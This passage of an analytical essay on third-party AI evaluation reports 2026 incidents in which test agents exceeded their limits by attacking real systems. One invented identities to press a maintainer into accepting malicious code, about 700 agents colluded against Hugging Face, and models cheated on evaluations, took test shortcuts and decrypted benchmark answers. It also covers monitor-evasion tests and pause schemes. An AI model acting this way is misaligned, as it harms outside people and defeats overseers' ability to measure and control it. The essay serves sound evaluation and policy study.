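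OpenAI said that strong results in its own evaluations over the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led to the decision. That explanation doesn't fit a loss of support. The evidence it published in September also came from its own staff and from Irregular. The part of the system card on cyber capabilities contains no results from UK AISI or CAISI, so their absence could not have caused OpenAI to lose the claim.

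In its main test, FrontierCyber, Irregular gives a model a goal on real software or hardware without planting a flaw for it to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the results by how hard the testers expected each challenge to be.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
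| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. The difficulty ratings are less convincing, since Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Astra failed all seven Elite challenges. That would happen about 3 per cent of the time if they were no harder for it than the Hard ones, so they probably are harder, but seven failures are weak evidence of a limit.

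Irregular and OpenAI also reached different findings on the question that mattered most for the Critical threshold. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it no further ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It then took another 12 hours to break into the official release. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

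The targets were different, so both findings can be correct. OpenAI also used its highest reasoning setting, allowed web access and let Astra direct up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested without access to the public internet. OpenAI lost its claim that Astra was below Critical because it tried harder to disprove it. A developer relying only on Irregular's results would have known that Astra was much more dangerous than Sol, but could still have argued that it was below Critical.

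Irregular's results also allow a rough comparison between companies. Its CyScenarioBench contains ten long attack scenarios, and Irregular told Epoch AI that scores from different companies were comparable.

| Model | Developer | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
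| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The scores for Sol and Astra are newer than Irregular's assurance to Epoch AI, so the comparison assumes that the benchmark has not changed since June. The comparison makes Irregular a shared source of evidence for four developers. It also suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI overtook each other during the year, as two companies improving at similar rates would.

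The developers therefore lost their cyber claims within months of each other mainly because the models had improved, not because the developers shared an evaluator. But because a successful break-in is easy to verify, these events can't show how well evaluators detect abilities that are harder to demonstrate. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a novel biological weapon, for example.

### Tests that reached real people and systems

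UK AISI discovered the incident that led it to stop testing when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one and had run seven models on them 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

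| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, Mythos 5 crossed the line in 21 per cent of its runs and Sol in 3 per cent. The difference is less reliable than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left public offers to cooperate and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5.

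UK AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It describes both choices as common practice in testing frontier models. It had accepted the risk for earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

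In several runs, an error in the task instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed by the intended route. This may have prompted some agents to try other methods, though others did so with correct instructions. The error could also cause a false negative, since a well-behaved model might give up on a task that it had the skill to complete.

OpenAI had a larger incident in July, when agents taking ExploitGym, a public benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working attacks, broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its infrastructure, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

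Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, also during testing.

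### What the incidents had in common

UK AISI and OpenAI each ran their own tests on their own systems, with different tasks. Neither describes a contractor or test environment that both used. Their accounts leave open whether any of the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents involved a common contractor.

A fault could spread most obviously through ExploitGym, because many developers and researchers can run it. Its maintainers have since released a version that keeps the test offline and stops agents installing software during a run, and OpenAI used that version for Astra. Because the test is shared, one correction improves it for everyone who adopts the new version. But UK AISI's account does not link ExploitGym to the institute's own incident, which happened on networks the institute had built.

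The assumptions about isolation also differed. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be cut off, and Anthropic had not meant to connect its models to the internet. UK AISI knew that its agents were online, and none tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's other systems. AISI lists a test, published in March, of whether agents could escape from such environments, but even a perfect barrier against escape would not have prevented the July incident.

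These organisations did share a habit of relying on the model to stay within its task. That was reasonable when models rarely had the skill or persistence to do anything else. As models improved, it became unsafe in several laboratories within a few weeks, much as Eckhardt and Lee's programmers tended to fail on the same hard inputs despite working independently. The disclosures also came close together partly because people had started looking. UK AISI began checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour after July, and Anthropic reviewed its own security tests.

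UK AISI and OpenAI also wrongly assumed that separate runs would not affect each other. Evaluators treat repeated attempts as independent tests of a model's ability, and use the spread of results to judge how certain they are. If one agent can leave help for the next, later attempts partly measure the first agent's work. In UK AISI's case, this would make the estimate of the model's ability too high as well as too certain.

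Cheating has a similar effect. A week before the July incident, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by an unintended route may score well without having the skill the task was designed to measure. For an inability claim, this error is safer than an undetected weakness in elicitation, because it makes the developer more cautious than the evidence requires. It can still hide a real weakness in the test. Once evaluators close the unintended routes, a drop in scores may also look like a drop in ability.

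METR examined the OpenAI incident, and UK AISI planned to have METR review its own incident. Using a shared evaluator makes it easier to notice a common cause, but if METR misjudges why agents behave this way, developers and UK AISI may all correct the wrong thing.

### An evaluator out of action

The July incident also showed that trouble with one developer's model can interrupt tests of another's. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but UK AISI stopped every related evaluation and blocked its staff from using every company's most capable models. It appears to have kept its highest-risk cyber tests on hold until about 1 October.

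| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | UK AISI stops the related evaluations |
| August | Anthropic pauses some external cyber tests |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| Early September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI |
| 28 September | UK AISI publishes a study of Astra in simulated environments |
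| 1 October | UK AISI describes its new security measures and the work that remains |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request |

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for the US government to test new models first, so that American systems would be secure before foreign partners received the models. An official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The source for the reversal is *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's story.

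The 17 days between the two news stories are therefore only a rough measure of how long the request was in force. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before Politico's story appeared. The company may already have been following the request or may have been reacting to the July incident. It said publicly only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. But as Ticong notes, Mythos 5 had also been limited to American organisations, and UK AISI had still been able to test it.

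These interruptions had different causes, and a different kind of backup would have helped with each. Another evaluator could have taken over while UK AISI repaired its test environment. When a developer withholds a model, a second evaluator helps only if the developer trusts it more. The White House request applied to a foreign government's institute and affected two developers at once, but the developers could still work with American evaluators such as METR and SecureBio. A group of evaluators that all depended on the same government's permission would have been more exposed to such a request.

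Britain could not easily have prevented the gap. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out a law requiring it. A legal duty might have changed Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, but it would also have left the company facing conflicting demands from two governments once the White House made its request.

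### What took the place of the missing tests

Developers released both Astra and Mythos 5.1 while UK AISI's highest-risk tests were on hold. OpenAI also introduced dots, a line of always-on agents powered by Astra, during the 17 days between the reports of the White House request and its reversal.

Outside organisations did examine Astra. Irregular tested its hacking ability, SecureBio tested its biological knowledge, and four private firms looked for ways around its safeguards. UK AISI ran four tests of how easily overseers could follow the model's reasoning, none of which required it to act as an agent. AISI found that Astra could follow a rule about the content of its written reasoning 93 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. AISI could not complete the agentic tests that would have shown how far this ability helps the model evade monitoring in practice. OpenAI says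 that testing time was limited but doesn't say whether the July incident was a reason.

The evidence on safeguards, on which Astra's release now depended, was probably the weakest replacement. When UK AISI examined GPT-5.5 in the spring, it developed a method in six hours that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. The four private firms found no comparable method for Astra. OpenAI had made the model much harder to trick, and refusals on one set of cyber tests rose from 59 to 91.5 per cent. But OpenAI counts an attack only if it unlocks forbidden help and leaves the model's ability largely intact, and UK AISI may have used a different standard. The safeguards probably did improve, but nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes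 from the change of testers.

Anthropic tested in simulations whether Mythos 5.1 would take harmful actions of its own accord. The model did something severely harmful in about 30 per cent of them, down from about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations don't predict real behaviour. They also address a different question from the missing tests, because a model can become better behaved while its hacking skill grows. Without those tests, there is no published comparison of the two companies' September models on UK AISI's common suite like the one from the spring.

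UK AISI's study of Astra, published 25 days after the model's release, shows how an outside evaluator can add to a developer's findings. OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries. In one set of tests imitating the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into nearby systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But in UK AISI's own simulations, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

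The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehaviour and still engage in another. OpenAI had developed its test in response to an incident it had experienced, and UK AISI simulated the kind of attack it had seen in its own laboratory. On 9 September, before UK AISI published, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures did not show that the model would behave reliably in other settings. UK AISI's result supported that warning, and users of Astra would have benefited from seeing the result before the release.

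An evaluator whose access has been restored still depends partly on the developer. UK AISI plans to monitor its cyber tests partly by reading summaries of a model's reasoning, which the developer's software provides. In its tests of Astra, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing during long simulated attacks. OpenAI has also said it will recommend security controls to outside testers for risky work. Both arrangements could make testing safer, but they give developers more influence over the conditions in which outsiders test their models.

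No inability claim is known to have failed because UK AISI was unavailable. Anthropic and OpenAI had already stopped relying on such claims for their strongest models' hacking ability, and their remaining claims about biology and AI research depended on other evaluators. The outcome could have been different if METR had been unavailable instead, because Anthropic relies on it for outside evidence to support its claim about automated research.

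## Does a common judgement help developers and governments respond together?

An evaluator such as METR supplies evidence for each company's claims. Rival companies and governments can also all read its findings, which may help them act at the same time. This is the main argument for having one body judge every company's models, even though the companies' claims would then share its errors.

The argument for a common judgement is that it lets companies and governments begin restrictions together, so nobody has to hold back a product while competitors go on selling theirs. On this argument, a single evaluator makes developers' models comparable by measuring them all on one scale. It has no model of its own to sell, so rivals can't dismiss its findings as self-serving. It also publishes those findings, so each company knows that the others have seen them.

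### How well the argument holds

UK AISI already provides something close to a common scale for cyber ability. It fits one trend to different developers' models, which it says helps governments prepare. But some models are hard to place on a scale. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that METR couldn't produce a clean score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model so often took shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases, instead of solving the problems. A common scale can also rank models correctly while understating all of them, as tests with small token budgets did. A correct ranking may be enough for a government that wants to treat similar models alike, but a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability also depends on how far that model is from being able to cause real harm.

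An outsider's findings are harder to dismiss than a developer's own, because a developer's warnings can look like advertising and its reassurances can look self-serving. After Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself and raised the idea of a coordinated pause, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). A government evaluator avoids those suspicions but raises another, that officials favour some companies over others. The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank, warned that secret rules for approving models could increase public distrust because of the risk of abuse and cronyism.

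Publishing evaluation results matters because it tells companies about each other's models. If an evaluator privately tells five developers that their models can break into well-defended systems, each learns only about its own model, and a company that holds back may be the only one to do so. If the evaluator publishes the findings, every company knows all five results and knows that the others do too.

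The US government chose a more private arrangement, a voluntary framework for reviewing new models that it agreed with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August 2026. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry don't know which models it covers, where the thresholds are or which trusted partners get early access. The companies at the meeting may have a common understanding of it, but a smaller developer or a foreign government can't tell whether a restriction on one company reflects a finding that applies to others.

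The last step is the weakest, because even a fully public finding gives no company a reason to stop first. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, urging the US government to back an international way of slowing AI development. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They agreed about the danger and had said so publicly, but they had no assurance that the other companies would stop. An evaluator could help provide that assurance only if the companies had promised to act on its findings and let someone check that they did.

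### Why a public finding carries extra weight

The publicity that helps people coordinate can also spread mistakes. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed a model in which many people each choose an action. Everyone wants the action to suit the true state of the world, and also wants it to be close to what others choose. Each person has a private signal about the truth and also sees a public signal that everyone else sees. The signals' errors are independent. In equilibrium, the weight each person puts on the public signal is

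α / (α + (1 − r)β)

Here α is the precision of the public signal and β is the precision of the private one. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other. When r is 0, people weight each signal in proportion to its precision, and as r rises they give more weight to the public signal.

Suppose developers choose how strictly to restrict their models, on a scale from 0 to 10. One developer's own tests suggest 6, while an evaluator's published report suggests 3. The two sources are equally accurate, so the best estimate of the right level is 4.5. If the developer cares equally about getting the answer right and matching its rivals, then r, the weight it puts on matching them, is 0.5. It gives the report two-thirds of the weight and chooses 4. If r is 0.75, it chooses 3.6. This is rational, because the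 report is evidence about both the danger and what its rivals will do.

If the report is wrong, every developer's restrictions are wrong in the same direction. Errors in private tests tend to cancel out across many companies, but an error in the shared report does not. Morris and Shin add that people have less reason to acquire private information if they will give it little weight. A developer that expects the whole industry to follow the public report might cut its own testing, which would remove one of the few ways to discover that the report was wrong.

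This doesn't mean that the evaluator should withhold its judgement. In *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to Morris and Shin, Svensson (2006) showed that a public signal does harm in their model only in unusual circumstances. The table uses their formula to calculate the expected squared error of people's actions for reports of different quality, with the error from private signals alone set at 1.

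| Precision of the public report, relative to private tests | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-eighth | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Four times | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

A report as precise as the private tests is always better than no report, even though people rely on it too much. Making a report slightly more precise can do harm only if it is less than an eighth as precise as the private tests. Svensson thought reports from central banks, the usual subject of this debate, easily met that standard because central banks spend far more on analysis than any private firm does.

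AI evaluators are in a weaker position than central banks because developers run most of the tests themselves and know their own models better than any outsider. Charnock and colleagues noted that UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outside report could therefore be less precise than the private information it displaces, though one eight times less precise would be extreme.

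Correlated errors are a more serious concern. In *Social Value of Public Information*, a response to Svensson, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but pointed out that the original model assumed independent errors. They gave an example with r at 0.5 in which a central bank can publish either of two reports. One has an error variance of 0.5, but half of that comes from a mistake that also affects people's private signals. The other has twice the variance but no shared error. The less accurate report leads to better decisions, with an expected squared error of 0.35, compared with 0.39. This result depends on the size of the shared mistake. With the smaller shared mistake that Svensson considered more sensible, the more accurate report leads to better decisions. An evaluator could therefore become more accurate by borrowing the developers' methods and still be less useful than a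 less accurate evaluator with its own methods.

James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's case against public information becomes considerably stronger when the central bank that publishes the information can also respond through its own policy. Similarly, a government that can restrict a model directly may have less need to influence companies by publishing its findings.

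One argument for publication is that acting together may be valuable in itself. Morris and Shin treated matching others as a zero-sum contest. *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2005) showed that common information raises welfare when people coordinate too little, as when one firm's investment makes another's more productive. Restrictions on dangerous models seem closer to this case, since one unrestricted model can undo everybody else's restraint. If so, some of the extra weight given to the public finding would be desirable.

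Developers may also not want to match each other, since a company might gain most by releasing a model while its rivals hold back. Morris and Shin found that people who want to differ from each other put too much weight on private information, so a public finding would influence them less than it should. Morris and Shin also assume a very large number of people, none of whom can affect the outcome alone, which poorly describes a few large AI companies.

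### Pausing together after a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that developers respond automatically to a common finding. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes their scheme. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and the developer of a model that fails stops further work on it. Other developers are notified and pause work on similar models. Work resumes after the capability has been investigated, ways to reduce the danger have been found, and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

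The scheme has several versions. In the loosest, each company faces public pressure to pause but decides for itself. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In the strictest, the companies sign a formal agreement with each other.

To decide which models count as similar, this auditor would need access to every participant's models and comparable results for them. It would have to tell rivals enough about a failure for them to act, without revealing trade secrets or showing attackers how to use the capability. It would also need a rule for periods when it couldn't test, as UK AISI couldn't for part of 2026. Treating a missing result as a pass would make the scheme useless then, but treating it as a failure would let a fault in one laboratory stop work across the industry.

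The scheme is also very sensitive to the evaluator's errors. Suppose five developers have similar models, and an evaluator misses a real capability 20 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless models.

| | Five independent evaluators | One evaluator whose errors affect all five models |
|---|---|---|
| All five models are dangerous, but nobody triggers a pause | 0.03% | 20% |
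| All five models are harmless, but somebody triggers a pause | 23% | 5% |

Sharing an evaluator prevents most needless pauses but makes missing a necessary one far more likely. Companies that lose money during a pause will notice the needless pauses they avoid much sooner than the necessary ones they miss. An agreement could reduce this tradeoff by letting several evaluators trigger a short pause and requiring further evidence to extend it.

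American competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its reasons. Felstead argues that a formal agreement to pause would run a significant risk of being treated this way. Using a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Safety may not be an accepted defence, since the Supreme Court rejected it when an association of engineers used it to justify a ban on competitive bidding. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for defecting, are also good evidence of an agreement. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than an agreement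 with each other.

Purely voluntary pausing is legally safer, but its record is poor. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research group, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. The letter had no agreed test for when to pause and no way to check compliance, so its failure is weak evidence against a scheme with such a test and compliance checks.

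### Similar restrictions in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to their most capable cyber models in 2026. Anthropic's partner programme was called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's was called Daybreak. If a common finding had led both companies to restrict access, that would support the case for shared evaluators. The table shows what happened, based mainly on Axios' reporting and Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

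| Date | Step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to partners | Anthropic's own discovery that the model could find and exploit old, hidden flaws |
| 7 May | OpenAI limits GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders | Tests that put GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone | Amazon's reported discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
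| 22 June | OpenAI updates GPT-5.5-Cyber and meets no similar restriction | A score slightly above Mythos 5's on a cyber benchmark |
| 25–26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies at the government's request | Officials' concern about its cyber ability |

The spring restrictions did not follow from a single finding, though they looked alike. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview from the day it announced the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks before it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the restricted version had fewer guardrails. When UK AISI found GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview, OpenAI was selling its model widely while Anthropic was keeping its model for partners. The companies seem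 to have disagreed about how far safeguards could make up for the models' abilities.

The government's handling of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that one judgement about ability led to similar treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic. A source told Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Fortune (2026) also reported that officials had found capabilities similar to those behind the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). But these accounts don't trace the decision to a shared evaluator's published finding, and the most direct explanation comes from one anonymous source. OpenAI still rated Sol below Critical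 in cybersecurity, so the government restricted the model even though the company had not withdrawn its inability claim.

The government's treatment of GPT-5.5-Cyber suggests that a high score alone did not trigger a restriction. The updated model scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8 for Mythos 5. Yet Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) noted that OpenAI was expanding its partnerships abroad while Anthropic couldn't let foreigners use its models. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because Fable 5 was a public model with a known hole in its safeguards, whereas OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to trusted defenders. But the government's order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to trusted organisations. Axios mentioned reports that personality clashes between Anthropic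 and the administration had played a part.

By July there was a simpler explanation for why the two companies' partner lists were alike. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a CNBC report, based on two sources, that the government was using a programme called Gold Eagle to decide who could use both companies' newest models. The White House described participation as voluntary. When one authority approves both lists, it is hard to tell from their similarity whether the companies would have reached the same decision from the same evidence.

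A developer's own disclosure seems to have moved the government most. Axios' account of the July petition credits Anthropic's April announcement with pushing the administration into the role of gatekeeper. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Department of Commerce announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Officials evidently didn't dismiss Anthropic's finding as self-serving, although UK AISI's tests soon supported it and may have helped persuade them. The July petition followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into other companies' systems during a test, which was an accident rather than a test result.

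None of these cases clearly shows that a shared evaluator's published finding led several companies to restrict their models. Such findings may still be useful, because governments may have relied on results they kept private. Both companies also wanted a more consistent process. In June Anthropic asked for a shared industry framework for judging how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is, and OpenAI said it was working with the government on a repeatable process for releases.

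### Keeping a common scale with fewer common errors

Developers and governments could keep the benefits of a common scale and reduce the damage from a shared mistake, most obviously by adding a second evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between assessments that check whether a developer's own tests support its conclusions and assessments that apply independent methods. Independent methods are more likely to expose a fault in the original method. The evidence for combining methods comes mostly from software, where fewer faults remained when one person checked the code and another tested it than when two people did the same task.

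Ideally, the second team should not know the first team's result. A team that expects to find nothing may stop too early, and one that has seen a public verdict has a reason to stay close to it, much as in Morris and Shin's model. This argument rests on common sense, not on experiments with AI evaluators. Keeping the first result from the second team would also delay publication until both had finished. The first evaluator could limit the harm from this delay by publishing any dangerous finding at once and withholding only clean reports until the second team finishes.

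A second evaluator can catch a shared evaluator's error by testing only some of the models. Suppose three developers' models have the same capability and a shared evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing it in all three. If a second evaluator with the same miss rate and independent errors tests one of the models, the chance that nobody finds the capability falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, because testing any one model can reveal an error that affects all three. All three models stay on the common scale, and the extra testing costs a third as much as testing every model again. The other two developers are protected only if the finding leads somebody to retest their models.

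The main difficulty with using several evaluators is that experts are scarce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The paper says future assessments may need several organisations to cover all the necessary expertise. Involving more organisations also means that more people know how to bring out dangerous abilities and that tests can go wrong in more places. eWeek reported that a configuration error during testing by Irregular had allowed a Meta model to reach the internet and attack an outside service. Since Irregular also tests for OpenAI, a weakness in its precautions could affect more than one developer.

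Evaluators can also hold back some of their tests so that models don't see them in training and developers can't prepare for them. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told agencies to create classified cyber benchmarks, as WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) reported. Opus 4.6 provided good evidence that published tests lose their value when it worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes, and if officials use a classified benchmark on everyone's models, a mistake in it could affect every result without anyone being able to find it. Sharing a secret test with a second evaluator would help catch mistakes but increase the risk of a leak. Evaluators could publish questions after retiring them, though those on the most dangerous subjects may still be too sensitive.

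Researchers could estimate how often an evaluator misses things by giving it password-locked models like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, with harmless hidden abilities standing in for dangerous ones. A more precise estimate would require more trials. If an evaluator misses 10 of 50 hidden abilities, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 34 per cent. If it misses 2 of 10, the range is about 3 to 56 per cent, which is almost useless. Each trial would also take weeks of experts' time away from testing real models. Even so, this is the only remedy here that would directly measure how much an evaluator misses, at least for abilities hidden on purpose.

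Somebody independent would have to run these trials. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American companies' financial auditors. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its standards could include hidden-ability trials. It would also strongly influence how every evaluator works, so a poor standard would spread to all of them.

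Disclosing dependencies would be much cheaper because it mostly requires paperwork. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Developers could similarly list in a safety case the evaluators, test sets, graders, software and model versions that support each claim. If researchers then discredited a shared test, such as one of Dyno's, anyone could see which claims depended on it. Some developers would object to naming confidential contractors or tests, and the evidence that disclosure improves decisions is thin. A list also wouldn't show whether two unconnected evaluators find the same capabilities hard to detect, so disclosure would work best alongside trials that measure what evaluators miss.

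Another group of proposals would stop developers from choosing and paying the people who judge them. Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and other ways of paying auditors. The best evidence is from Gujarat, where random assignment, central payment and back-checks together cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Central assignment would help less in a field such as automated AI research, where METR is almost the only candidate. It also lets one office decide who is qualified. If that office rated evaluators by how closely they followed an approved method, they would feel less pressure to please developers but would become more alike.

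Finally, a law could guarantee evaluators access to models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the largest developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and that the government have the power to block dangerous releases. An Illinois law, SB 315, does part of this by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill because it has no power to compel them to share models. The interruption in the autumn is good evidence that this goodwill can fail.

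A legal right of access would make an evaluator more dependable but not more accurate. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would review the developer's own evaluations and risk reports, which might leave faults in a shared method uncorrected. Each new legal duty would also take up the time of the same few experts. Government approval of models may also weaken other checks. The Cato Institute asks whether a developer would still be liable for harm if it had made a false safety claim and officials had approved the release. If approval protected developers from lawsuits, they would have less reason to look for mistakes that the government's evaluator had missed.

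### One strong evaluator or several weak ones

Many of these remedies need more evaluation organisations, and there may not be enough skilled people to staff them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call technical staff UK AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Dividing the available experts among several organisations could leave each one without the range of skills needed to elicit a model's full capabilities. Developers could then collect several clean reports from evaluators that all lacked the skills to find dangerous capabilities, and the number of reports would make the developers' claims look better supported than they were.

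A second evaluator can be useful without being nearly as good as the first, provided that it doesn't weaken the first. Suppose a strong evaluator misses 5 per cent of dangerous capabilities. Adding a second that misses half of them, but whose errors are independent, reduces the chance that both miss a capability to 2.5 per cent. If the second evaluator hires so many of the first one's staff that the first one's miss rate doubles to 10 per cent, the chance that both miss a capability returns to 5 per cent, so the money spent on the second evaluator hasn't reduced the risk.

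The margin is much smaller if the second evaluator works the same way as the first. If it also misses 90 per cent of what the strong evaluator misses, adding it reduces the joint miss rate only from 5 per cent to 4.5 per cent. A rise in the strong evaluator's own miss rate to about 5.6 per cent would cancel that benefit. A government with a limited budget should therefore recruit the second team from people the first would not have hired, such as laboratory biologists or specialists in industrial control systems. It should also investigate when a weak evaluator reports a positive finding, but give that evaluator's clean reports very little weight.
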